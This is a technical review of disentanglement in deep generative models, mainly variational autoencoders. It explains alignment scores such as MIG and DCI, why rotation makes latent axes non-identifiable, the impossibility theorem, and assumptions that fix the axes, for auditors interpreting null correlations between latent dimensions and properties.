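# Axis-aligned latent dimensions in deep generative models, and how to read a null correlation with a property

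## Latent dimensions, properties and the disentanglement hypothesis

A deep generative model is a neural network that produces new examples of data, such as images, molecules or sentences, after training on many existing ones. Many of these models compute each output from a latent code, a list of numbers that does not appear in the data and that the network learns to use. Changing these numbers changes the output. Each position in the list is a latent dimension, or axis. People who audit these models would like single dimensions to have a readable meaning, so that one tracks a molecule's solubility and another its size. They usually check for this by correlating every dimension with the property of interest, and often none of them correlates. Whether that is surprising depends on how training shapes the code and on what it means for a model to represent a property.

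### A variational autoencoder for pictures of shapes

Much of the research on this question uses the variational autoencoder (VAE), and a common test dataset is dSprites, which consists of small pictures of flat white shapes. It has one picture for every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions, or 737,280 in all. A property is anything one can measure in a picture, such as the shape's horizontal position or the number of white pixels.

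A VAE has two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a picture $x$ and returns a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2$ for each latent dimension $j$. The code $z$ is a random draw from the Gaussian distribution with those means and variances. The decoder takes $z$ and returns the probability that each pixel is white. The prior $p(z)$ is a fixed distribution that the codes should follow overall, usually independent standard normal variables, one per dimension. Decoding a $z$ drawn from the prior produces a new picture. Researchers usually describe an existing picture by the encoder's means, without the random draw. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, trained more than 14,000 models of this family, each with ten latent dimensions, twice the number of factors in dSprites.

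Training maximises the following quantity, on average over the pictures:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left(\log p(x|z)\right)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes and $p(x|z)$ is the decoder's distribution over pictures. The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the picture from its code. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for this picture is from the prior. With Gaussians it is a sum over dimensions, $\tfrac12\sum_j(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-\ln\sigma_j^2-1)$. A passive dimension has mean 0 and variance 1 for every picture, so it adds nothing to this sum but contains only noise. A model with ten dimensions and five factors to encode has room for several passive dimensions.

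The original VAE has β = 1. Averaged over the data, the KL term equals the mutual information between picture and code (how much one reveals about the other) plus the divergence between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. Raising β therefore limits how much the code can contain about the picture and pushes the codes as a whole towards a distribution with independent dimensions. In *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) split this divergence further to isolate the total correlation, a measure of how strongly the latent dimensions depend on one another. They argue that a high β works because it penalises this quantity. When they raised the weight on total correlation alone, their models were better aligned than ordinary ones with the same high β, in which the limit on information had made the code less useful.

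### From factors in the data to axes in the code

The idea that a code should separate the factors behind the data predates the VAE. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) proposed that the success of learning algorithms depends largely on how much their representations "entangle and hide" these explanatory factors. They assumed that several factors generate the data and tend to vary independently, and aimed to separate as many as possible while discarding little information. They left open how to turn this goal into a training criterion. The same review praised distributed representations, in which each concept involves many features and each feature is involved in many concepts, which is hard to reconcile with giving each factor its own axis.

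*Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) gave a working definition under which a representation disentangles the underlying factors if a simple transformation of it, such as a linear one, predicts them, ideally from only a few of its elements. This is weaker than requiring one axis per factor. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues introduced a training criterion in *β-VAE* (2017), presenting the reweighted objective as a way to discover interpretable, factorised codes from raw images without labels. In 2020, Locatello and colleagues described the common intuition in its strict form, that a change in one factor should change one element of the representation, but added that no formal definition was widely accepted. Here, the disentanglement hypothesis is the claim that a good representation gives each underlying factor its own latent dimension or small group of dimensions.

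It is easy to confuse the claim that a few underlying factors generate the data with the claim that training will give each factor its own axis in the model.

For dSprites, the claim about the data is true by construction. For other data, it can be hard even to say what the factors are. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, give the example of a resistor in a circuit, whose temperature, resistance, current and voltage can all be measured. Temperature determines resistance, and current and resistance determine voltage, so the four quantities have only two degrees of freedom. A code that contains temperature and current is complete, and so is one that contains all four. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, give the example of fruit pictures, where type and colour are different concepts but far from independent.

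Even when the factors are clear, a model can fail to give each one its own latent dimension. Locatello and colleagues proved that no unsupervised method can guarantee this separation without assumptions about both the model and the data. It is also impossible if there are more things to encode than dimensions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) notes that research on disentanglement generally assumes there are enough dimensions, whereas dictionary learning, a family of methods for finding features inside language models, assumes there are not. The property an auditor measures also need not be a factor. For example, the number of white pixels in a dSprites image depends on both shape and size, which a perfectly aligned code puts on separate axes.

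### Four things "the model represents it" can mean

An auditor might make four different claims about a code $z$ and a property $y$. The property is *recoverable* if some function of the whole code predicts it. It is *linearly recoverable* if a weighted sum of the latent dimensions predicts it. *One dimension carries it* if a function of a single $z_j$ predicts it and the other dimensions are barely related to it. The code *controls* it if a stated change to $z$, followed by decoding, changes $y$ in the output. Small codes for the shape pictures are enough to show that one of these claims can hold when another fails. In the table, $u$ and $v$ are the shape's horizontal and vertical position, measured from the centre, and $\theta$ is its rotation.

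| Code | Property | Recoverable? | Linearly? | One dimension? | How to control it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1=u,\; z_2=v$ | $u$ | yes | yes | yes | move $z_1$ |
| $z_1=(u+v)/\sqrt2,\; z_2=(u-v)/\sqrt2$ | $u$ | yes | yes | no | move both equally |
| $z_1=\cos\theta,\; z_2=\sin\theta$ | $\theta$ | yes | in part | no | move around the circle |
| $z_1=u,\; z_2=v$ | distance from the vertical midline | yes | no | yes | move $z_1$ |

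A property is recoverable if it is linearly recoverable or if a single dimension carries it, but neither of these conditions implies the other. An audit by correlation can miss the distance from the midline, because the first latent dimension determines it exactly but has zero correlation with it when positions are distributed symmetrically about the midline. For the rotation, a linear fit on both dimensions explains about 61% of the variance when $\theta$ is uniform over the circle. How the two dimensions share that 61% depends on where the angle's range starts. If it runs from 0 to $2\pi$, the sine accounts for all of the 61% and the cosine has zero correlation with the angle.

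The claim that a property can be recovered from the code is weak when the property is measured on the model's own output. If the decoder is deterministic, every property of the output is a function of the code. If a predictor then fails to recover the property, it had too little data or was too rigid. The claim is stronger for properties of pictures fed to the encoder, because the encoder may have dropped them. Locatello and colleagues probably saw this happen on a variant of dSprites with patches of Munch's *The Scream* as background, where the reconstructions lost the shape.

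A latent dimension can also predict a property without controlling it. For example, a code might have position on $z_1$ and size on $z_2$. If large shapes are mostly on the right in the training pictures, $z_1$ predicts size rather well, but changing $z_1$ alone moves the shape sideways without changing its size. Finding this out requires a traversal, in which one changes the code along a chosen direction and decodes the results. Conversely, a dimension can control a property with which it has no correlation, as when changing $z_1$ changes the shape's distance from the midline.

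### Two alignment scores

Researchers usually measure how well factors match axes with a single number, called an alignment score. The common scores require data in which every example is labelled with the values of its factors.

Chen and colleagues introduced the mutual information gap (MIG). For each of $K$ factors $v_k$ one computes the mutual information with every latent dimension and subtracts the second-highest value from the highest. One then divides by the entropy $H(v_k)$, the most that any dimension could supply, and averages:

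$$\mathrm{MIG}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{j_k};v_k)-\max_{j\neq j_k}I(z_j;v_k)}{H(v_k)},\qquad j_k=\arg\max_j I(z_j;v_k)$$

A MIG of 1 means that each factor has one dimension that determines it and that no other dimension contains any information about it. To compute MIG for continuous values, one first sorts them into bins; Locatello and colleagues used 20.

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, start from prediction instead. Their framework has three scores, disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, hence the name DCI. One trains a probe (a simple model that predicts each factor from the code) and extracts from it a matrix of importances, where $R_{ij}\ge 0$ is the contribution of dimension $i$ to the prediction of factor $j$. The disentanglement score $D$ is then

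$$P_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k}R_{ik}},\qquad D_i=1+\sum_{j=1}^{K}P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij},\qquad D=\sum_i\rho_iD_i,\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\sum_jR_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}R_{ij}}$$

$D_i$ is 1 if dimension $i$ matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The weights $\rho_i$ keep passive dimensions from counting. The score falls quickly as importance spreads across factors. With two factors, a dimension whose importance splits 90 to 10 gets 0.53. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor across the dimensions, and informativeness is the probe's accuracy.

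### What a rotation does to them

Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be independent standard normal variables, and let the encoder add independent Gaussian noise of variance 1/3 to each, so that $z_1=v_1+e_1$ and $z_2=v_2+e_2$. The squared correlation between $z_1$ and $v_1$ is $1/(1+\tfrac13)=0.75$. Two jointly Gaussian variables with squared correlation $S$ have mutual information $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-S)$ bits. So $z_1$ gives 1 bit about $v_1$ and $z_2$ gives none, which makes the gap for $v_1$ 1 bit. By symmetry, the gap for $v_2$ is also 1 bit.

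Now turn the code by 45°:

$$z_1=\frac{v_1+v_2}{\sqrt2}+e_1,\qquad z_2=\frac{v_1-v_2}{\sqrt2}+e_2$$

Each dimension has a squared correlation of 0.375 with each factor, or 0.34 bits of mutual information. The highest and second-highest values are equal, so the gap between them is zero and MIG is zero. With a linear probe, $D$ is also zero, because each dimension has the same weight for both factors. The rotation loses no information, since reversing it restores the original distribution exactly, noise included. The two dimensions together still give 1 bit about $v_1$, and a linear regression on both still explains 75% of its variance. Smaller rotations shrink the gap less, to 0.92 bits at 10° and 0.45 bits at 30°.

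Chen and colleagues designed the mutual information gap (MIG) to penalise codes that are not aligned with the axes. A low MIG is therefore not evidence that the model has failed to learn the factors.

### Criticisms and replies

Eastwood and Williams wrote that rotation can invalidate two of their own scores, disentanglement and completeness, but not informativeness. If the data depend on a linear combination of factors with a spherically symmetric distribution, one can recover those factors only up to a rotation, so disentanglement and completeness depend on an arbitrary angle.

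MIG also falls to zero when the code contains no information. In *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, Vu, Wan and Wei (2026) studied a VAE with linear networks and Gaussian data. They proved that for any β above 1, the training updates they analyse drive the information in the code to zero, and MIG with it. The collapse is probably this abrupt partly because their decoder can learn any noise covariance, and so can match the covariance of the data without using the code. In image models, disentanglement scores typically peak at a moderate β and then decline. A MIG of zero can therefore mean either that the code is rotated but still contains all the information, or that it has collapsed and contains none.

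The best way to address both problems is to report several scores together. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) added explicitness in *DCI-ES*, which is high when a very simple probe predicts the factors as well as any other probe. A linearly mixed code then has perfect informativeness and explicitness but zero disentanglement, whereas a collapsed code loses informativeness. They also showed that if the simplest probe is linear, perfect informativeness and explicitness mean that the code matches the factors up to an invertible linear map. If disentanglement and completeness are also perfect, and the code has as many dimensions as there are factors, only the order and signs of the dimensions remain undetermined.

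MIG and DCI disentanglement also measure different things. MIG compares dimensions for a given factor, so it does not penalise a dimension that serves several factors, and Locatello and colleagues conclude that it measures completeness. They show two models of coloured 3D scenes that look about equally disentangled. One has a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77, and the other has 0.33 and 0.94, so the two scores rank the models in opposite order. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar disagreement on the same kind of data, with the β-VAE first on MIG and DIP-VAE-II first on DCI. Across large sets of models, however, the two scores correlate more closely than most pairs of scores do. Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI formula, ideally computed twice, once from a probe's importances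 and once from mutual information.

Computing it twice is sensible because the score depends a good deal on the probe. Eastwood and Williams gave the same VAE a disentanglement score of 0.67 with lasso regression (a sparse linear method) and 0.86 with a random forest. The plain VAE scored slightly higher than the β-VAE with lasso (0.67 against 0.66) but lower with the random forest (0.86 against 0.90).

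Some factors are better encoded on more than one axis. An angle encoded on a single axis has to jump where the circle closes, as Carbonneau and colleagues point out, while encoding its sine and cosine on two axes keeps it continuous. MIG penalises this two-axis code because both dimensions are informative about the angle. DCI disentanglement does not, because each dimension encodes only one factor, and Joshi and colleagues found that it stayed near 1 for codes of this type.

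The same group looked for settings in which the scores mislead, using codes built by formula so that they knew whether each one was disentangled. When one factor was a function of another, as resistance is of temperature, DCI disentanglement fell even for a perfectly aligned code. Having many more dimensions than factors inflated the score instead. A linearly mixed code scored about 0.42 with one and a half times as many dimensions as factors, and about 0.80 with ten times as many. This is a concern for anyone auditing a model with hundreds of latent dimensions and a handful of labelled properties, although it is not yet known how often trained encoders produce such codes. The group recommends scoring a code of pure noise alongside the real one and using far more samples than dimensions.

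Both scores are still used well beyond the VAE. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) reports them for diffusion models, and *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) applies the DCI-ES scores to features that interpretability methods extract. They suit an audit less well, partly because Locatello and colleagues got stable values from 10,000 labelled examples but much less stable ones from 100. DCI disentanglement is also undefined for an auditor with a single property, because $K=1$ and the logarithm to base $K$ does not exist. MIG and completeness still work in that case, and both measure how far one dimension stands out from the rest.

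## Does the training objective fix the latent axes?

Rotating a code by 45° reduces both alignment scores to zero, although the code loses no information. So it matters whether training favours one orientation over another. With a standard Gaussian prior, the model fits the data equally well in any orientation.

### Rotating the code and undoing it in the decoder

Take a model with a standard Gaussian prior on $n$ latent dimensions and a decoder $p(x|z)$. Let $R$ be a rotation, that is, an $n\times n$ matrix with $R^\top R=I$. Now build another model with the same prior, whose decoder first applies $R^\top$ to the code and then does exactly what the original decoder did. Its distribution over pictures is

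$$\int p(x|R^\top z)\,p(z)\,dz=\int p(x|w)\,p(Rw)\,dw=\int p(x|w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

The first step substitutes $z=Rw$, which leaves volumes unchanged because $|\det R|=1$. The second uses $p(Rw)=p(w)$, which holds because the density $(2\pi)^{-n/2}e^{-\|w\|^2/2}$ depends only on the length of $w$, and a rotation preserves lengths. The right-hand side is the original model's distribution, so the two models generate the same pictures with the same probabilities, and more data cannot help to choose between them. However, a picture that had the code $w$ in one model has the code $Rw$ in the other.

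Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) use this argument in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* to illustrate a more general result. They prove that changing the prior does not remove the problem if the new prior is still the same for every example.

A VAE's objective also involves the encoder, so one has to rotate the encoder's distribution too. For every β, the reconstruction term stays the same because the new decoder undoes the rotation, and the KL term stays the same because rotation leaves the prior unchanged. A penalty on total correlation does not fix the axes either once the overall distribution of codes matches the prior, since the dimensions of a standard Gaussian are independent in every orientation.

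The argument requires a decoder that can undo the rotation and an encoder that can represent the rotated distribution. The decoder can usually do this easily. If its first layer multiplies the code by a weight matrix $W$, replacing $W$ with $WR^\top$ undoes the rotation. The number of weights and their sum of squares stay the same, so a penalty on that sum is equal for both decoders. The encoder often cannot represent the rotated distribution, because it usually has a separate variance for each latent dimension and no covariances.

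### The same problem in older statistics

A model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions of the data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a simple example of a model that is not. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and reports heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on $\mu/\sigma$, so no amount of data can determine $\mu$ itself.

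Factor analysis has had the rotation problem for decades. It models the data as $x=As+\text{noise}$, where $s$ contains uncorrelated Gaussian factors with variance 1. Replacing $s$ by $Rs$ and $A$ by $AR^\top$, where $R$ is a rotation, does not change the distribution of $x$. Counting also shows that the data cannot determine $A$, because a Gaussian is fully described by its means and covariances, and $n$ observed variables have only about $n^2/2$ distinct covariances, too few to fix the $n^2$ entries of a square $A$. The rotation does not matter if one only wants the subspace that the factors span.

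If the factors are not Gaussian, the linear problem has a solution. Suppose that a shape's horizontal position $a$ and vertical position $b$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Their sum $t=a+b$ and difference $d=a-b$ are uncorrelated, so we cannot tell from covariances alone which pair is the original. But $t$ and $d$ are not independent, because $d$ must be close to 0 when $t$ is close to 0 or 2. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this kind of dependence. A sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to Gaussian than its parts, so ICA searches for the linear combinations that are least Gaussian. It recovers the original variables up to order, sign and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian.

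A neural network can also learn nonlinear functions, so the axes are ambiguous again. For a given $t$, the difference $d$ is uniform between $-m$ and $m$, where $m=\min(t,2-t)$. The ratio $r=d/m$ is therefore uniform between −1 and 1 for every $t$, so it is independent of $t$. The pair $(t,r)$ determines the shape's position just as well as $(a,b)$ does, and both pairs consist of independent, non-Gaussian variables, so we cannot tell from the distribution of positions which pair is the true one.

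Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998; journal version 1999) proved in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* that there are always infinitely many solutions if the function that mixes the components is unrestricted. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes the absurd consequence that any observed variable could pass the independence test for a hidden component, because for any two observed variables one can construct a function of both that is independent of the first. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that deep generative models also have the old rotation problem, since they tend to start from uncorrelated Gaussian variables with equal variances.

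### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) turned these observations into a theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any prior with a density under which two or more latent dimensions are independent, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ from the latent space to itself such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, but every component of $f(z)$ depends on every component of $z$ ($\partial f_i/\partial z_j\neq0$ almost everywhere, for all $i$ and $j$).

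The proof reduces every such prior to the Gaussian case:

1. Replace each latent dimension by its cumulative probability, which gives independent uniform variables.
2. Apply the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function to each, which gives a standard Gaussian vector.
3. Multiply by a rotation matrix that has no zero entries. There are infinitely many, for example $I-2vv^\top$ for suitable unit vectors $v$.
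4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

With two uniform dimensions and the matrix $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$ in step 3, the point (0.5, 0.9) maps to about (0.82, 0.18). Raising only the first coordinate, to 0.6, gives about (0.86, 0.23), so both outputs change. But across the whole distribution, the two outputs are still independent and uniform.

Suppose a method finds a code perfectly aligned with the factors $z$. The same pictures could also have come from a world whose real factors are $f(z)$. A method that uses only the pictures would produce the same code there, but each dimension of the code would mix all the real factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, stress that this remains true with infinite data.

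The theorem shows that the distribution of the pictures is not enough to identify the code, but it does not predict which of the equivalent codes a given network will learn. Real data may come from processes with more structure than the theorem assumes, and a network may be more likely to learn the code that matches that structure. In the example with uniform factors, the equivalent decoder must first compute the inverse of an awkward function, so training may well lead to the simpler decoder. This argument is much weaker with Gaussian factors, because the extra function is only a matrix multiplication. The theorem also does not apply to methods that use labels. Its proof covers only priors with independent dimensions, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for other priors.

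### What happened in more than 12,000 trained models

The same paper tested what training does in practice. The experiment crossed six methods with six regularisation strengths, 50 random seeds and seven data sets, for a total of 12,600 combinations. All models had the same convolutional architecture and optimiser settings. The methods were the β-VAE and five relatives. AnnealedVAE gradually raises the permitted KL divergence during training. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise total correlation, using different estimators. DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II push the covariance matrix of the codes towards the identity. The data sets were dSprites, three variants with colour, noise or a painted background, and three other object image sets (Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D).

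The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. On Cars3D, a good run could beat a bad one even when its regularisation strength was worse. The authors conclude that seeds and hyperparameters matter more than the method. The seed accounts for the largest of the three shares, since strength adds only 22 points to the method's 37. The authors fixed the six strengths for each method in advance, so some methods might have done better with other values.

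Locatello and colleagues found no clear pattern linking reconstruction error, KL divergence, the training objective or estimated total correlation to better disentanglement, so these measures offer no reliable way to recognise a lucky seed. They also tested whether good settings transfer. Settings chosen with one seed matched or beat a randomly selected model 80.7% of the time on the same data set and score, but only 59.3% of the time on a different data set. When the score differed too, the figure was 54.9%, not much better than chance. An auditor therefore can't infer much about a particular trained copy from a published disentanglement result for its architecture.

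Some runs scored well, so perfect rotational symmetry cannot be the whole explanation. If nothing in training distinguished the axes, random initial weights would leave the codes in arbitrary orientations, and almost every run would score badly. Something in these models therefore favours aligned codes, most likely the encoder's separate variance for each dimension.

Most of these methods try to make the dimensions of the *sampled* code independent, but researchers then analyse the encoder's *means*. In experiments, the total correlation of the sampled codes generally fell as regularisation increased, but that of the means generally rose. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises correlations between the means.

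The encoder's noise can produce this difference. Suppose two dimensions have means with variance 0.1 and correlation 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise with variance 0.9 to each. The sampled dimensions then have variance 1 and correlation 0.09. Under a Gaussian fit, their total correlation is 0.004 nats, compared with 0.83 for the means. An auditor who tests the means should therefore expect them to be correlated, even if training penalised dependence, and a property that follows one of them may correlate with several.

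### Assumptions that fix the axes

Making the axes identifiable requires an additional assumption that a rotation would violate. Researchers have found several such assumptions, which differ in what they leave undetermined.

**Labels or environments.** Khemakhem and colleagues let the prior depend on an extra observed variable $u$, such as a class label or a time index, and assume that the latent dimensions are independent given $u$. This can rule out some rotations of the latent axes. For example, say two Gaussian dimensions both have variance 1 in environment A, but have variances 1 and 4 in environment B. Rotating the code by 45° leaves the dimensions independent in A. In B, both rotated dimensions have variance 2.5 and their correlation is −0.6, which no prior with independent dimensions can match. If A and B differed only in their means, the rotated dimensions would be independent in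 both environments, and the prior would not rule out the rotation.

The general result is similar. It assumes that different codes give different noise-free outputs and that $u$ changes the latent distributions in suitable ways. One can then recover the latent variables up to a separate transformation of each and a linear mixing of the results. If $u$ changes more than the means, the mixing usually reduces to a reordering. However, the prior has to use $u$ during training, so labels that an auditor collects afterwards don't fix the axes of a generator trained with a single Gaussian prior.

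The method in *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) needs no labels and allows the factors to depend on one another. It builds on an earlier theorem, which assumes that the joint density of the factors jumps at certain values of each factor, whatever the values of the others. In two dimensions, these jumps form a grid parallel to the axes. A smooth invertible map can bend the grid but cannot remove the jumps, so one can look for a code in which the grid is straight again. This determines which grid cell each example belongs to, up to the order and direction of the axes, but not the example's position within the cell.

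The Cliff method adds a penalty that encourages sharp edges in the density of each latent dimension and keeps those edges in the same place as the other dimensions vary. On pictures of two balls whose position densities had such edges, the mean correlation between recovered and true coordinates was 0.71, against 0.61 for the better of two alternatives. On Shapes3D, where the method's assumption holds less clearly, the DCI disentanglement score was 0.80, against 0.70 for the β-VAE. The authors also used this score, which requires labels, to select seeds and settings, so the Shapes3D comparison does not show what the method achieves without supervision. The penalty is also in tension with the usual standard Gaussian prior, because a code that follows that prior exactly has no sharp edges in its density.

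*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) assumes that the columns of the decoder's Jacobian are orthogonal everywhere. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the code, with one column for each latent dimension. Orthogonal columns mean that a small change in one factor moves the output at right angles to the effect of any other factor. A further technical condition excludes interactions that appear only when several factors vary together.

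An orthogonal Jacobian is not enough to fix the axes. For example, the position of a ball on a rectangular field has an orthogonal Jacobian in both Cartesian and polar coordinates (distance and angle from the centre). The paper therefore adds one of two conditions. Either the factors are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, and the decoder behaves regularly at the extremes of their ranges, or the factors are bounded and every combination of their values can occur. Polar coordinates fail the second condition because the ball can be further from the centre towards a corner than towards a side. Under either condition, only the order of the factors and the scale, possibly nonlinear, on which each is measured remain undetermined.

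The authors trained 720 normalising flows, which are generative models with an invertible network, on synthetic data. Flows with and without the orthogonality penalty fitted the data equally well, but only those with it came close to recovering the factors. This is better seen as an example of the extra structure that the impossibility theorem shows to be necessary than as a challenge to the theorem, as the authors present it, because the theorem's map $f$ will generally destroy the orthogonality. The condition on Gaussian factors also matters for ordinary VAEs. If two factors are Gaussian and affect the output equally strongly, rotating them preserves both the prior and the orthogonality, so their axes remain arbitrary.

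*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) starts from models that have no decoder. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns by predicting the code of one observation, such as the next video frame, from the code of a related one. For one such method, LeJEPA, earlier work proved that if the state of the world is Gaussian and changes over time in a particular linear way, the best possible code equals the true state up to a rotation. No test based only on the distribution of the codes can remove this rotation, for the reason given at the start, and applying ICA to the codes after training also fails.

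The paper examines how the observations depend on the code. The *footprint* of a factor is the set of observed variables that it affects. If two factors have different footprints, rotating them together gives two dimensions that each affect every variable in both footprints. The rotation with the fewest dependencies is therefore the unmixed one. The paper proves that choosing this rotation recovers every factor, up to order and sign, if no two footprints are identical and the effects of different factors do not cancel. Footprints may overlap, and one may contain another.

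In practice, the method estimates the dependencies by fitting local linear regressions of the observations on the code, then chooses the rotation that makes the coefficients sparsest. It works on a model that has already been trained. When two factors had the same footprint, the method found the plane they span but not the individual axes, as the theory predicts. Shared footprints may be common with raw pixels. In dSprites, horizontal and vertical position can probably affect all the same pixels, so the picture would have to be described in some other way for their footprints to differ. All the experiments used simulated or rendered data.

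### What an auditor can check

None of these assumptions can be fully inspected, because each concerns the unknown factors as well as the trained model, but several have measurable consequences.

| Assumption | What one can measure | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| The latent distribution varies with a label | Whether training used a prior that depends on the label; whether the variances of the code differ between labels | Whether the real factors are independent given the label |
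| The density has axis-aligned jumps | Histograms of the code, for single dimensions and for pairs | Whether the jumps belong to the factors of interest |
| Factors act at right angles | Angles between the columns of the decoder's Jacobian | Whether the process behind the data has this structure |
| Footprints differ | Which outputs change when a labelled factor changes; whether a linear regression on the code predicts that factor | Factors without labels |

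The use of labels is the easiest item to check, since it only requires reading the training code. Jumps are also fairly easy to check. Barin Pacela and colleagues point out that one can look for them in a small neighbourhood of each point, whereas many competing assumptions concern the whole distribution. Their method uses only single dimensions and pairs because density estimates become unreliable in many dimensions.

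To test whether the axes change the output in perpendicular directions, one can move a code slightly along each axis, decode, and compare the changes. If the decoder produces text or molecular strings, one has to compare the probabilities it assigns to each symbol, because the symbols themselves change in steps. Directions in a large output space are often nearly perpendicular anyway, so the angles mean little unless one repeats the measurement on a randomly rotated code. Even a clear result would describe only the decoder. Simon and colleagues treat orthogonality as a definition of what should count as a factor, not as a property to verify in a data set.

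An auditor without access to any of this can still reason as in the proof above, by writing down the rotated model, with $R$ applied to the code and $R^\top$ applied to the decoder's input. The axes are arbitrary if the prior stays the same, no term of the objective gets worse, both networks can represent the rotated version, and the model uses no label or time order from the training data. In that case, there is no reason to expect a property to line up with one of the axes. The auditor should check these conditions before running any correlations.

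## When variational autoencoders align with their axes, and with what

Rotating the code leaves the likelihood unchanged, but the encoder of an ordinary VAE usually cannot represent the rotated noise, because it outputs no covariances between latent dimensions. This restriction probably became standard because it makes the computation easy. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) showed that it gives some orientations of the code a lower loss than others. The loss is lowest when the axes are the directions in which the code has the most and the least effect on the reconstruction. These directions need not correspond to the properties that an auditor has in mind.

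### How the encoder's noise selects an orientation

For each picture, the encoder adds independent Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_j$ with variance $\sigma_j^2$ to each latent dimension. Low noise is expensive, because the KL term contains $-\tfrac12\ln\sigma_j^2$ for every dimension. High noise is also expensive, because it moves the output away from the picture. Let $J$ be the decoder's Jacobian and $c_j$ its $j$th column, which gives the change in the output per unit of $z_j$. For small noise, the expected squared movement of the output is

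$$\mathbb{E}\|J\varepsilon\|^2=\sum_j\|c_j\|^2\sigma_j^2$$

There are no cross terms because the noise is independent across dimensions.

Now hold the KL term constant, which fixes the product of the variances, and look for the variances that minimise this sum. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the minimum for $d$ dimensions is

$$d\Big(\prod_j\|c_j\|^2\sigma_j^2\Big)^{1/d}$$

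The sum reaches this minimum when every dimension contributes the same amount, so a dimension with a large effect on the output should have little noise. Since the product of the variances is fixed, the orientation of the code affects this minimum only by changing the product of the column lengths.

Rotating the code and undoing the rotation in the decoder changes the columns of the Jacobian $J$, but not the volume of the (possibly slanted) box that has them as edges. The product of the box's edge lengths is at least its volume, and the two are equal only if the edges are perpendicular. The noise therefore does the least damage when the columns of $J$ are orthogonal. An encoder with a full covariance matrix could rotate its noise together with the code, so the damage would be the same in every orientation.

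Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a linear decoder that has two latent dimensions and three outputs:

$$(x,y)\;\mapsto\;(4x+y,\;-3x+y,\;5x-y)$$

The squared column lengths are $16+9+25=50$ and $1+1+1=3$, so the noise adds $50\sigma_x^2+3\sigma_y^2$ to the expected squared error. In units where $\sigma_x^2\sigma_y^2=1$, the minimum of this sum is $2\sqrt{50\cdot3}\approx24.5$, with $\sigma_x^2$ only 3/50 of $\sigma_y^2$. After a 45° rotation, the squared column lengths are 30.5 and 22.5, and the minimum rises to $2\sqrt{30.5\cdot22.5}\approx52.4$. It rises because both rotated dimensions strongly affect the output, whereas in the original basis most of the noise can go on $y$, which has little effect. The original basis is still slightly worse than the best one, since a turn of about 5° makes its columns exactly perpendicular and lowers the minimum to 23.2.

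### Active and passive dimensions

This derivation keeps the logarithm of each variance in the KL term but drops the variance itself, which is reasonable only if the variance is small. Rolínek and colleagues therefore assume what they call the polarised regime, in which every latent dimension is either active or passive. Active dimensions have a noise variance far below 1, while the decoder ignores passive dimensions, which contain almost nothing but noise.

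The assumption held well in their experiments, which compared the KL term with its simplified version. On dSprites, the difference stayed below 3% for the last 97.8% of training with five latent dimensions and the last 90.6% with ten. On four other data sets, it stayed below 3% for at least the last 96.7% of training.

In a linear VAE, a direction of variation in the data becomes passive, dropping out of the code, if its variance is below β times the decoder's noise variance. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (Kalinin, 2026) recovers this known result from a more general model. A property with a weak effect on the output can therefore disappear from the code when β is high. Rolínek and colleagues found that when β is very small, the KL term is too weak to orient the code.

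An auditor should identify the passive dimensions before testing anything, because correlation does not depend on scale. The means of a passive dimension can vary by a hundredth of a unit and still correlate with a property, although the decoder does not use them. Rolínek and colleagues counted a dimension as active if the standard deviation of its means across pictures was above 0.5.

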